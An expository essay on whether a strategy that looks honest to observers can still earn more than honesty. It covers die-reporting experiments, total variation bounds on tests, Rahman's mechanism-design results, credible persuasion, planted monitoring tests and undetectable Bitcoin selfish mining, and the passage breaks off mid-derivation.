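# Can a strategy that looks honest to every observer still extract unfair reward?

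## What it means to look honest, and what a test can show

A participant in a market, a computer network or an examination can break the rules and still leave the same evidence as an honest participant would. Economists, cryptographers and statisticians have all studied such conduct, using different terms. They all ask whether a strategy that looks honest to every observer can still earn more than honesty would.

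*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) studies a simple form of the problem. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number, and higher reports earned more money. Suppose, for simplicity, that the experimenter pays one euro per point. An honest player earns 3.50 euros on average, while a player who ignores the die and reports a six earns 6. The experimenter cannot tell that this report is a lie, because about one in six honest players also reports a six. But if there are 600 players, honest reporting would produce about 100 sixes, and a count of 150 would be more than five standard deviations above that. The experimenter would then know that some players lied, but not which ones.

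### The terms

A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every possible situation, and it may include random choices. The honest strategy is the one the rules prescribe, and any other strategy is a deviation.

An observer's view is everything that observer gets to see. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on proofs in cryptography, defines a party's view of a protocol as its own input, its own random bits and every message it received. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) uses a much narrower view, in which an observer of Bitcoin sees the blocks of transactions that participants eventually publish and the links between them, but no timestamps. Both choices are legitimate, but a strategy that looks honest in a narrow view may be easy to detect in a wider one, so a claim that a strategy is undetectable means little unless we know which view it refers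 to.

An honest explanation is an account of how honest participants could have produced the view, for example "everyone followed the rules and the network was slow this month". A deviation is undetectable if its view has the same probability distribution as it would under some honest explanation that the observer would accept. A single reported six is compatible with honesty, but the strategy "always report six" fails this test because it produces a six every time, while a fair die produces one only one time in six. Over two rolls, the chance of an honest double six is already down to 1 in 36.

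When an observer sees several quantities, a strategy looks honest only if all of them together match what honest behavior would produce. Say a farmer reports a good or a bad harvest each year, and the buyer also has the rainfall records. The marginal distribution of the reports is how often each report occurs, regardless of rainfall. The joint distribution is how often each combination of report and rainfall occurs. A farmer who reports "bad" in the right share of years, but in the wrong years, can match the marginal distribution without matching the joint distribution. In *Detecting Profitable Deviations*, Rahman (2011) defines a false reporting strategy as undetectable only if reports and the payer's other information have the same joint distribution as under truthful reports.

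A deviation is profitable if its expected reward is higher than that of the honest strategy. The fair share is the reward the honest strategy would have earned in the same circumstances. Bitcoin miners use computing power to compete for the right to add blocks to a shared ledger, so the fair share of a miner with 10% of the computing power is roughly 10% of the blocks. Bahrani and Weinberg point out that when messages take time to travel, honest miners no longer earn exactly in proportion to their power, so the fair share has to be calculated separately.

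### Knowing that someone cheated, and knowing who

The 600 dice players show that an observer can detect a deviation without being able to name the deviator. How much harder it is to name the deviator depends on the evidence the observer has. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns reporting tosses of a fair coin. If the share of heads does not settle at one half, the observer can easily identify the culprit by checking each player's tosses separately. In a harder version, each head moves a marker one step to the right and each tail moves it one step to the left. With fair coins, the marker is certain to keep returning to its starting point. The problem is whether an observer who sees only the tosses can tell who is responsible if the marker stops returning.

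A cheat who wants to keep the marker to the right of its starting point must push it right whenever the honest player's tosses move it left. To avoid an obvious surplus of heads, the cheat must also push it left when the honest player's tosses move it right, which keeps the marker unusually close to the start. But each honest toss raises the squared distance from the start by one on average, so the marker can stay close only if the cheat's tosses lower it, and an observer can measure that drop.

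The general theorem covers any goal that honest players reach with certainty. If one player deviates and the group misses the goal, some rule for assigning blame identifies the deviator, with zero probability of blaming an innocent player. If honest players miss the goal with a small probability, below ε, the chance of blaming an innocent player is at most 2√((k − 1)ε) for k players. With two players and ε of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 2%.

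But these conditions are generous. The observer knows exactly how each player should behave, sees who made every move, has an endless record, and faces only one deviator. In Bitcoin, the observer can't reliably see who made each move, because a miner can use a fresh pseudonym for each block. Bahrani and Weinberg therefore allow for a situation in which it is clear that someone is deviating but nobody can tell who, or how to punish them. For partnerships, Rahman and Obara (2010), in *Mediated Partnerships*, find that incentives can work without identifying the culprit if, for each profitable deviation, some behaviour of the group would let an observer statistically clear at least one person.

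### Three strengths of looking honest

A deviation looks honest in the strongest sense when the view it produces has exactly the same distribution as one with an honest explanation. No test can then tell the two apart, however clever it is or however much computing power it uses. Bahrani and Weinberg hold their miner to this standard.

A weaker standard asks only that the two distributions be close. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which Chatterjee, Li and Vasudevan (2026), in *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions*, call statistical distance. To compute it, take every possible view v, find the gap between its probability under honesty, P(v), and its probability under the deviation, Q(v), add up the gaps and halve the total:

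TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

The total variation distance is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when no view can arise under both. It is 5/6 between a fair die and a player who always reports six. Suppose an observer sees one view and uses any method to say "deviation" or "honest". The probability of saying "deviation" when there is one, minus the probability of saying it when there is none, is at most the total variation distance, and the best method attains it.

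Cryptographers often use a still weaker standard, which requires that no feasible computation can tell the distributions apart with more than a negligible advantage. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the secret key, and "negligible" means that the advantage eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. A pseudorandom generator can meet this standard even though its output distribution is far from random. It stretches a short random seed, say 128 bits, into a million bits that look like coin tosses. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, so the total variation distance from true coin tosses is almost 1. An observer with unlimited time could list every possible output and check the string against the list. Nobody can do that in practice, and if the generator is sound, no shortcut exists either.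 Its soundness depends on an assumption about which problems are hard, so this kind of honest appearance is conditional in a way that the other two are not.

### What a test can show

Observers in ordinary life mostly rely on statistics. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Auditors form an expectation of what a firm's accounts should look like and investigate figures that fit it badly. Anti-doping authorities track an athlete's blood values over years and check whether natural variation could explain them. In both cases the null hypothesis is the set of honest explanations, and the observer accuses when the data fit none of them well enough. The test's false-positive rate is the probability that it flags an honest participant, and its power is the probability that it flags one who deviates.

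A simple inequality ties the two together:

power ≤ false-positive rate + TV(P, Q)

In the proof, a test is a list A of views that trigger an accusation. Its false-positive rate is P(A) and its power is Q(A). The difference Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the largest such difference over all possible lists, which equals the total variation distance between P and Q. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) states a slightly more general inequality that also covers tests that accuse with some probability between 0 and 1.

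If the distance is zero, the power equals the false-positive rate, so the test does no better than accusing people at random. If the distance is positive, the inequality gives an upper limit on power that the best test may not reach. For one roll from the player who always reports six, with a false-positive rate of 5%, the limit is 5% plus the distance of 83%, or 88%. The best test accuses 30% of the people who report a six, which catches the liar 30% of the time and an honest player 5% of the time. With two rolls, the observer can accuse everyone who reports a double six, which catches this liar every time and wrongly accuses fewer than 3% of honest players.

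Testing more people also leads to more false accusations. An observer who applies a test with a 5% false-positive rate to 100 honest people will accuse five of them on average. Capitaine and colleagues deal with this by dividing the permitted error among the players. This makes each test stricter, so the observer needs more data to catch anyone.

### Telling 1.1% from 1.0%

Detecting small deviations takes a lot of data. Bitcoin's network sometimes discards a block after a miner has produced it, and the discarded block is called an orphan. Suppose that 1.0% of blocks become orphans under honest mining, that the observer knows this rate exactly, and that a deviation raises it to 1.1%. Suppose also that each block is orphaned independently of the others, as in Bahrani and Weinberg's model. The observer counts orphans and reports a deviation if there are too many, with a false-positive rate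 of 5%, and wants 80% power.

The standard formula for the number of blocks, with p₀ = 0.010 and p₁ = 0.011, is

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal curve that correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. The top of the fraction comes to about 0.2514 and the bottom is 0.001, so n is about 63,000 blocks. Bitcoin aims for a block every ten minutes, or 144 a day, which makes the wait some 440 days.

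An observer who stops early has little chance of detecting the deviation. The expected number of orphans in one day of blocks is 1.4 under honesty and 1.6 under the deviation. The total variation distance between the two counts is about 0.05, so no test of the count with a 5% false-positive rate can have more than about 10% power. After 30 days, the best such test detects the deviation about one time in six. Repeating the 5% test every day would raise the overall false-positive rate, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. For continuous monitoring, Capitaine and colleagues use tests that control the false-positive rate no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

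All of this assumes that the observer knows the honest rate. If that rate could be anywhere up to 1.05%, depending on how fast messages travel, the observer must avoid accusing honest miners at any rate in that range, and so has to distinguish 1.1% from 1.05%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the data needed, to about 261,000 blocks, or close to five years. If the honest rate could itself be 1.1%, no sample size is enough. The deviation and one of the honest explanations then give the same distribution of blocks over any period, so a test that keeps to its 5% false-positive rate has only 5% power. *Optimal Sparsity Testing in Linear regression Model* (2019) contains the general version as a lemma. When the null hypothesis is a set of distributions, any one of them, or any mixture of them, can replace P in the bound. In practice, the honest explanation closest to the deviation limits what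 the observer can detect.

### When looking honest earns no more than honesty

The bound also limits what the deviator can earn. Suppose the payer computes the reward r(v) from the view v alone, and the honest distribution P is fully known. A look-alike strategy then has to reproduce P itself, so it earns the same average of r(v) over P as the honest strategy, whatever the function r is. Rahman makes the same point about an agent who sends reports to a payer. Under any payment scheme, the agent expects the same payment from an undetectable strategy as from truthful reports.

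For the dice players, this means that anyone whose reports actually follow the distribution of a fair die earns an average of 3.50 euros a roll. A player who copies numbers from a random-number table instead of rolling the die breaks the rules but earns no more than this.

The result extends to approximate matches. A payment rule, like a test, assigns a number to each view, so the same inequality applies. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by M, the deviation gains at most M times the total variation distance. Capitaine and colleagues prove a version for repeated games in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player whose choices stay within ε of the agreed probabilities in every round gains at most ε on average. They think it "extremely hard, if not hopeless" to catch deviations arbitrarily close to the agreed play, but this bound lets them tolerate those deviations. The argument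 also applies to the cryptographers' standard if the payment rule is feasible to compute. If the rule paid the deviator noticeably more, an observer could use it as a test to detect the deviation.

The inequality also implies that a player can't gain without changing the distribution of reports. A dice player who raises the average report from 3.5 to 3.8 gains 0.3 on a scale that spans 5 euros, so the distribution of a single report must have shifted by at least 0.06. Because the distribution for a fair die is known, about 200 rolls are enough to detect this gain with 80% power in a test at the 5% level.

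However, a deviator can get around this result if any of three of its assumptions fails. One is that the observer knows the honest benchmark. Suppose an experimenter hands out dice, some of them slightly lopsided, without knowing which player got which. An average of 3.8 now has an honest explanation. A player with a fair die can report the numbers a lopsided die would have produced and collect an average of 0.3 extra per roll for as long as the game lasts, because the observer can't tell this player from an honest one with a lopsided die. A Bitcoin miner exploits the same kind of uncertainty by withholding blocks in a way that looks like network delay.

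Another assumption is that some observer sees all of the player's reports together. Suppose a player is meant to roll two dice and report one number to each of two clerks, and a machine pays a bonus whenever the numbers match. Honest players match one time in six. A dishonest player rolls a single die, reports the same number to both clerks, and collects the bonus every round. Neither clerk can detect this alone, because each hears numbers with the marginal distribution of a fair die. The cheating shows only in the joint distribution. If the clerks compared notes for five rounds, they would find five matches, which has a probability of 1 in 7,776 under honest play. An auctioneer who deals with each bidder in private can benefit from the same kind of separation. But separating observers does not always make cheating profitable. If there were no bonus and each clerk paid out the number he heard,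 the trick would gain nothing on average, because the expected total of the two payments depends only on the two marginal distributions.

The remaining assumption is that the view includes everything the participant cares about. Suppose a courier is supposed to roll a die each morning to choose one of six routes. All the routes pay the same, and the employer checks that each comes up about a sixth of the time. A friend tells the courier which route is quickest that day, and the quickest route varies as evenly and unpredictably as a die roll. If the courier always takes that route and reports having rolled it, no test can distinguish the reports from honest ones. The courier earns exactly the honest wage but finishes work earlier. Rahman divides such a gain into the change in payments and the change in what the agent gets from the decision itself. When the strategy is undetectable, the first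 is zero under every payment scheme but the second remains, so the employer cannot solve the problem by adjusting the wage. The employer could solve it by checking the reports against traffic records, because an honest die roll would pick the quickest route only about one day in six.

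## An agent paid for reports that cannot be checked one by one

The courier's employer could not solve the problem by adjusting the wage. Rahman works out exactly when payments can solve a problem of this kind. In Rahman's setting, a principal bases decisions on an agent's reports, as when an insurer asks a customer about their health or a manufacturer asks a supplier about costs. The principal cannot check any single report, but may later see something correlated with the truth.

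The agent has a private type t and reports a type s, which may be false. The principal then sees a signal y, which has probability p(y | t) when the true type is t. The signal could be output, an inspection result, another agent's report or pure noise. The principal has committed in advance to a decision for every combination of report and signal, and Rahman calls this plan the allocation. The agent also pays an amount m(s, y), which depends on the report and the signal and may be negative. An allocation can be implemented if some payment scheme makes truthful reporting the best choice for every type.

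Let Δv(t, s) be what type t gains from the decision itself by reporting s instead of t. Truthful reporting is best if, for every t and s,

Δv(t, s) ≤ Σ_y p(y | t) [m(s, y) − m(t, y)]

The right-hand side is how much more the liar expects to pay than an honest agent of the same type.

A reporting strategy can be written as a table of probabilities π(t, s) that the agent is of type t and reports s. It is undetectable if, for every type t and signal y,

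Σ_s π(s, t) p(y | s) = Σ_s π(t, s) p(y | t)

The left-hand side is how often the principal sees the report t together with the signal y. The right-hand side is how often they would occur together if all reports were true.

This condition is hard to meet because the lies have to balance. Rahman gives an example with three types in which every deviation is detectable. One type always produces a certain signal, one produces it half the time, and one never does. If equal numbers of the two extreme types posed as the middle type, their combined signals would match the middle type's. But too few agents would then report the extreme types, and nobody else could make up the shortfall without producing the wrong signals.

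Rahman proved that, with finitely many types, an allocation can be implemented if and only if every undetectable deviation is unprofitable. The condition is easily seen to be necessary because, as with the courier, no payment scheme can stop a deviation that is both undetectable and profitable. It is more surprising that the condition is sufficient, because one payment scheme has to deter every possible lie at once, and a fee that deters one lie may encourage another.

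### Why one payment scheme is enough

The proof uses an imaginary game in which the principal chooses a payment scheme and the agent chooses a reporting strategy. The principal then pays the agent whatever that strategy gains over honesty, including gains from both the decision and the payments. The agent can always get zero by telling the truth. The allocation can be implemented exactly when the principal, choosing first, has a scheme that never lets the agent get more than zero.

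The principal's task would be much easier if the agent had to choose its strategy first. Suppose the agent announces a detectable strategy. Some combinations of report and signal then occur more often than they would under honesty, and others less often. The principal charges the agent for the first group and pays it for the second, so the agent loses money on average. The principal can scale up these payments until the loss outweighs anything the agent gains from the decision. If the agent announces an undetectable strategy, payments make no difference, but by assumption the strategy isn't profitable.

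The minimax theorem states that the order of moves does not matter in a finite game like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss. So if the principal can counter each strategy with a scheme designed for it, some single scheme counters them all.

### A fee that works and a fee that cannot

Suppose an agent's type is equally likely to be Low or High for each report, and the principal has no informative signal about it. The agent gains 10 by reporting High when the type is Low, and loses 4 by reporting Low when it is High. An agent who swaps every report still reports High half the time, so the principal sees nothing unusual. Compared with honest reporting, swapping earns the agent an average of (10 − 4)/2 = 3 more per report.

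No fee for reporting High prevents the swap. The fee must be at least 10 to deter the agent from reporting High when the truth is Low. But if the fee exceeds 4, then when the truth is High the agent would rather report Low and lose 4 than pay it. Either lie alone would be easy to deter and would change how often the principal hears "High". The swap combines the two lies so that these changes cancel out.

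The types need not be equally likely. If only 20% of agents were High, all of them could report Low while a quarter of the Low types reported High, and the reports would still have the right frequencies. Rahman notes that whether an allocation can be implemented never depends on prior beliefs about types.

If High would lose 12 by reporting Low, any fee between 10 and 12 works. The swap is still undetectable, but now it loses 1 per report on average, so nobody wants to use it.

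In the example with a loss of 4, suppose we add an inspection that High passes 90% of the time and Low 60%. The swap becomes detectable because agents who report High under it pass only 60% of the time. Suppose those who report High pay a after a pass and b after a fail, while those who report Low pay nothing. High stays honest if 0.9a + 0.1b ≤ 4, and Low stays honest if 0.6a + 0.4b ≥ 10. If High's average fee is 4, the most High will accept, subtracting it from Low's condition gives 0.3(b − a) ≥ 6, so b must exceed a by at least 20. Charging 2 after a pass and 22 after a fail is just enough.

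If the pass rates are 90% and 89%, the same calculation gives 0.01(b − a) ≥ 6, so the gap must rise to at least 600. The principal would have to pay the agent 56 after a pass and charge 544 after a fail, and honest High types would fail one time in ten. Rahman assumes that agents care only about their average payment, but a real agent might well refuse this gamble or be unable to pay. If no two payments can differ by more than 100, the agent still gains at least 2 per report from the swap under any scheme, even though a patient observer could detect it.

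### Infinitely many types

With infinitely many types, the principal may be unable to deter every profitable deviation even if each one is detectable. In one of Rahman's counterexamples, the agent's type t can be any number from 0 to 1. The signal is 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, and every type above 0 gains 1 by reporting 0. Every deviation is detectable, but an agent of type 0.001 who reports 0 produces the incriminating signal, a 1, only once in a thousand reports on average, so the penalty for it must be at least 1,000. For type 0.0001 it must be at least 10,000, and no finite penalty deters every type. Offering types near 0 a large bonus for reporting truthfully and then producing a 1 would also fail, because higher types produce a 1 more often and would claim to be near 0 to collect the bonus.

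Rahman's general theorem therefore requires a finite number D such that, for every deviation,

gain from the decision ≤ D × detectability

Detectability is the total difference between the probabilities of each report and signal under the deviation and under honesty, a version of the total variation distance. In the counterexample, the ratio of gain to detectability grows without limit as t approaches 0. If the gain also shrank in proportion to t, a penalty of 1 would deter everyone. With finitely many types, D is finite whenever undetectable deviations are unprofitable, but it can be too large to be practical, as with the gap of 600.

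### Persuading an audience that sees only frequencies

Some settings have no payments to adjust. Many universities publish how many students get each grade, but outsiders can't check whether each student deserved theirs. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who announces a policy for assigning messages to cases. The audience sees how often the sender uses each message, but not which cases receive it, so the sender can reassign messages undetected as long as their frequencies stay the same. Lin and Liu call a policy credible if no such change benefits the sender, given how the audience responds to each message.

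In one of their examples, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good, the rest are bad, and the price is fixed. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 from a bad one, so they buy only if the car is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer gets 2 from selling any car, 1 from keeping a good one and nothing from keeping a bad one.

The dealer would like to pass every good car and three in seven of the bad ones. Then 60% of the cars pass, half of those are good, and buyers are just willing to buy them. The dealer earns 1.2 per car. But the dealer could secretly fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones. Buyers would still see 60% of cars pass and would still buy those that pass, while the dealer would keep the good cars and earn 1.5 per car. Buyers who understand this incentive won't trust a pass. Lin and Liu prove that no credible policy sells any cars in this example, which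 leaves the dealer with only 0.3 per car.

The next example changes the sender's payoffs. A school has 30% strong students and 70% weak ones, and an employer has the same payoffs as the car buyer. The school gets 2 when it places a strong student, 1 when it places a weak one and nothing otherwise. It can make the same undetectable swap, but that would replace strong graduates with weak ones and cut its average payoff from 0.9 to 0.6. So the policy is credible, although nobody can check whether the school follows it. The school and the employer both gain most from placing strong students, whereas the dealer would most like to keep the cars that buyers most want.

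The general test is a condition called cyclical monotonicity. Take any list of pairs (θ₁, a₁), …, (θₙ, aₙ) that occur under the policy, where θ is the true state of a case and a is what the audience does in response to the message. Let u be the sender's payoff, and let aₙ₊₁ = a₁. The policy is credible if and only if every such list satisfies

Σ u(θᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Σ u(θᵢ, aᵢ₊₁)

The condition is that the sender must not gain by giving each case the response meant for the next one in the list, and the last case the response meant for the first. For the dealer, selling a good car and keeping a bad one yields 2 + 0 = 2, but keeping the good car and selling the bad one yields 1 + 2 = 3, so the condition fails. For the school, the original assignment yields 2 and swapping the responses yields 1, so the condition holds.

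To see why checking cycles is enough, imagine the cases as tokens sorted into boxes, one box per response. If someone rearranges the tokens but leaves the same number in each box, another token must replace each one that leaves a box. The moves therefore form closed loops, and the rearrangement can be profitable only if at least one loop is.

Jean-Charles Rochet had found the same condition in 1987 for agents who report to a principal with no informative signal. Rahman shows that every undetectable strategy in that case is a mixture of permutations, in which the types trade reports among themselves. With two types, the only permutation apart from honesty is the swap, so comparing 10 with 4 or 12 was enough to settle the earlier example. Rochet's condition guarantees that suitable fees exist. Lin and Liu's sender pays no fees, but the fixed frequencies have a similar effect, because a dealer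 who must pass exactly 60% of cars can pass one more bad car only by failing another car.

If the sender's payoff depends only on what the audience does, every policy is credible. A dealer who cared only about the number of cars sold would gain nothing by swapping them. This is another form of the earlier result about rewards that depend only on the view. Often, though, the sender also cares about the true state. Lin and Liu study a used-car market where prices adjust to buyers' beliefs. A seller who could commit to a policy would reveal the quality of every car and sell them all. But if buyers see only the message frequencies, no credible policy earns the seller more than revealing nothing.

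These results depend on the audience seeing very little. If the dealer's customers compared their cars after a few months, they would find that none of the cars that passed were good, when half should have been. In other models, the sender can deviate in different ways. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), for example, the audience suspects that the sender has carried out further investigations and not disclosed them.

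### Planting deviations to test a monitor

A principal who has no informative signal about an agent's work can sometimes create one. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check every night that the till matches the bills. If the till nearly always matches, Bob can report a match every night without counting the money, and his reports will look almost exactly like those of an honest employee. A bonus for either report would only lead him to make that report without counting. Under a flat wage, he has no reason to lie or to count.

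In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Ann knows whether she took money, and Bob can find out only by counting, so she can compare his reports with what she did.

Rahman works out the payments for a monitor called Robinson and a worker called Friday. Watching Friday costs Robinson 1. The principal usually asks Friday to work but sometimes secretly asks him to shirk. If the principal asks Friday to work 90% of the time, Robinson gets 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting shirking. If Robinson watches, he collects 2 on average and has 1 left after the cost of watching. If he rests and always gives the same report, he collects 1 on average, whether he reports work or shirking. Both choices leave him with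 1, so he is willing to watch, and slightly higher payments would make him prefer it.

The principal loses some output whenever Friday shirks on request. Rarer requests reduce this loss but require larger payments. If Friday shirks on request only one time in a thousand, Robinson must get 1,000 for reporting it. When payments must stay between −z and z, Rahman proves that the principal can enforce a pattern of behaviour if and only if no deviation gains more than z times its detectability, averaged over the secret instructions.

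Robinson might also have deviations that no planted test can reveal. Rahman argues that these don't call for further monitors. If a deviation by the monitor is undetectable, it produces the same distribution of reports as proper monitoring whatever the workers do, so it exposes shirking just as well. If Bob finds an easier and equally accurate way to count the till, Ann has no reason to stop him.

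Planted tests are common. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens, and that retailers hire "mystery shoppers" to secretly evaluate their staff.

The main weakness of these tests is collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what the principal asked him to do, Robinson can report correctly without watching. Rahman modifies the payments so that Friday has no incentive to share this information for free, but with only these two agents, nothing prevents Robinson from buying it. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain of guardians who monitor one another, where any two neighbours can make a private deal to avoid a punishment. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

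### Checks that the agent can fail on purpose

In Rahman's reporting model, the agent can't influence the signal. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025), the principal chooses a pass-fail test after hearing the report, and the agent can fail it on purpose. For example, a student can leave a question blank, and the examiner can't tell whether the student knew the answer.

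This rules out some payment schemes that would otherwise work. In the example with Low and High, the principal could cut the required gap from 20 to 10 by charging agents who report Low an extra 10 if they pass the inspection. The charge would discourage High from posing as Low, because High passes more often. But if agents can fail on purpose, everyone who reports Low will do so to avoid the charge, and it will have no effect.

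Ball and Kattwinkel also work out which test to use. Ideally, an agent who reported their type truthfully is more likely to pass it than any other available test, and an agent who lied is more likely to fail it than any other. They also define more generally what makes a test best at screening out impostors. If each type has such a test, the principal can use it whenever that type is reported, whatever the decision at stake.

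They also limit the punishment. With unlimited penalties, an imperfect check would be almost as good as a perfect one, as the example with a one-point difference in pass rates suggests. In their sales model, a buyer who fails the check leaves without the good and pays nothing, so the accuracy of the check matters a great deal.

Suppose buyers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100 euros and the good costs nothing to make. Without verification, the seller's best price is 50 euros, which brings in 25 euros per potential buyer. Now suppose honest buyers always pass the check, while a buyer who understates their valuation by d euros passes with probability e^(−d/50), which is 82% for a lie of 10 euros and 37% for a lie of 50. Under Ball and Kattwinkel's formula, the seller should serve everyone with a valuation above about 36 euros, at prices that rise with valuation from about 36 to 64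 euros. Revenue rises to about 30 euros per potential buyer, compared with 50 under perfect verification.

A buyer who values the good at 100 euros could claim to value it at 90 and, if the check didn't catch the lie, pay 57 euros instead of 64. The seller could not tell this buyer from an honest one. But the liar has an 18% chance of failing the check and getting nothing, so the buyer would gain about 35 euros on average by lying, compared with 36 by being honest.

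## A Bitcoin miner whose withheld blocks look like network delay

Bitcoin has no principal who could redesign the payments or plant a test. Its software pays miners by a fixed rule, and a large miner can exploit the rule by publishing some blocks late. Bahrani and Weinberg ask whether a miner can profit this way while leaving only the traces a slow network would leave.

### How withholding blocks pays

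Each block points to one earlier block, and its height is the number of pointers from it back to the first block. Miners find blocks by guessing solutions to a computational puzzle, and a miner's chance of finding the next one equals its share α of the total computing power. An honest miner always builds on the longest chain it knows and publishes each block it finds immediately.

When two blocks appear at the same height, Bitcoin's rule is that each miner builds on the one it received first, according to *The Rich Get Richer in Bitcoin Mining Induced by Blockchain Forks* (2025). Once one branch becomes longer, everyone adopts it, and the blocks on the other branch become orphans.

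Only blocks on the longest chain earn rewards. A block currently earns 3.125 bitcoins plus transaction fees, according to Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg in *Selfish Mining Under General Stochastic Rewards*. After every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. So in the long run, a miner's income depends on its share of the blocks in the longest chain, and it can raise that share by orphaning other miners' blocks.

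Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed how a miner with less than half of the computing power can earn more than its fair share by withholding blocks. The selfish miner keeps a new block secret and starts on the next one, while everyone else is still mining at the height it has already filled. Suppose it loses all ties because its blocks always arrive second. If the others find the next two blocks, their branch overtakes the secret block, which becomes an orphan. If each side finds one of the next two, the selfish miner has two blocks against one, publishes both and orphans the rival block. If it finds both, it has three secret blocks and can orphan several rival blocks in a row. It releases its blocks one at a time to match the others', and publishes everything when its lead shrinks to one.

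Withholding the first block risks losing it. For a miner who wins a fraction γ of ties, the risk is profitable only with more than (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) of the computing power. This threshold is a third if the miner wins no ties, a quarter if it wins half of them, and zero if it wins them all. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, computed the best possible strategies and found that they lower the one-third threshold only slightly, to about 32.9%. They also proved that a miner with a fraction α of the computing power can't earn more than α/(1 − α) of the blocks with any strategy, because each of its blocks can displace at most one of the others'.

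Withholding blocks takes time to become profitable, because it doesn't help the miner find more blocks and at first only reduces the number that earn a reward. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) notes that selfish mining can't beat honest mining until the difficulty has adjusted.

### Conflicts that come in clusters

Honest miners also produce conflicts, because a miner may find a block before hearing about someone else's. In Bahrani and Weinberg's model of delay, two miners sometimes find blocks in the same round, and this is equally likely at every height, regardless of what happened at earlier heights. A slower network makes conflicts more frequent, but they remain independent of one another.

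Selfish mining produces many more conflicts. In the model in *Bitcoin Blockchain Dynamics* (2015), it raises the number of orphans from about 0.5 to 10.8 a day. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) treats long periods with many orphans as a sign of possible selfish mining. A slow network could also explain a high orphan count, but not how the conflicts are arranged.

When a selfish miner has 40% of the computing power and loses all ties, about 42% of heights are contested in the simple model without delay. After an uncontested height and then a contested one, the next height is contested only 16% of the time, because the miner has to find the next two blocks before anyone else finds one. After two contested heights in a row, the next is contested 80% of the time, because the miner usually has a comfortable lead by then. If delay caused the conflicts, both figures would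 be 42%. Bahrani and Weinberg prove that no amount of delay in their model can reproduce the pattern of ordinary selfish mining.

*Twisted by the Pools* (2022) looks for a different sign, the same miner finding consecutive blocks too often. This test only works if it is known who made each block, which miners can hide by using pseudonyms. It can also flag honest miners. Bahrani and Weinberg point out that if miners favour their own blocks in a tie, whoever finds the next block tends to win the previous conflict too, which produces consecutive blocks without any withholding.

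An error in estimating a miner's computing power can have the same effect. In *Consecutive Block Patterns Don't Match What Hashrate Predicts*, sorukumar (2026) found that Foundry, a large group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, had produced runs of seven or more blocks 3.17 times as often as expected. The calculation assumed Foundry had about 24% of the computing power, its average since 2021. A reader pointed out that its share had been closer to 30% when the runs occurred. With that figure, the ratio fell to 1.19, which could easily be luck.

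### Choosing which heights to contest

Bahrani and Weinberg's miner avoids clusters of orphaned blocks by passing up some chances to orphan a block. An ordinary selfish miner with five hidden blocks would use at least four of them to orphan other miners' blocks. The undetectable version publishes some of them before anyone can compete, which reduces its profit.

They begin with a warm-up in which the miner wins every tie. The miner chooses a target β for the fraction of heights with a conflict. Suppose it has i hidden blocks at the moment when someone creates the first block at height h − 1. Other miners can reach height h first only by finding the next i + 1 blocks in a row, so the probability that the strategic miner gets there first is

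P_h = 1 − (1 − α)^(i+1)

If the miner reaches height h first, it labels the height contested with probability β/P_h, and otherwise uncontested. If someone else reaches it first, the height is uncontested. The miner publishes an uncontested block as soon as there is a public block at the height below, so nobody has time to produce a rival. It holds back a contested block until a rival appears at the same height, then publishes its own and wins the tie.

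With α = 0.4 and β = 0.01, the first three label probabilities are:

| Hidden blocks (i) | Chance of reaching the height first (P_h) | Chance of labelling it contested (β/P_h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.50% |
| 1 | 64% | 1.56% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 1.28% |

When the miner has no hidden blocks, it therefore publishes 39 out of 40 new blocks immediately, as an honest miner would. When it is ahead, it has more opportunities to cause a conflict and takes a smaller fraction of them.

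The proof that the conflicts are independent is short. When the first block at height h − 1 appears, the probability that height h will be contested is

P_h × β/P_h = β

This holds for every possible history, including whatever the miner is hiding, so earlier heights give no information about the next one. For example, two conflicts followed by an uncontested height have probability β × β × (1 − β), the same as if network delay had caused the conflicts. The only requirement is that β/P_h not exceed 1. Since P_h is never less than α, any β up to α works.

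### What a conflict is worth

The miner's reward depends on β and on δ, the share of conflicts it wins. Consider 1,000 heights with α = 0.4 and β = 0.01. Ten heights have two blocks each, so there are 1,010 blocks, and the miner makes 40% of them, or 404. Ten of these are in conflicts and the other 394 are uncontested. If the miner wins all ten conflicts, it ends up with 404 of the 1,000 places in the chain. In general, its share is

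α(1 + β) − β + δβ = α − (1 − α − δ)β

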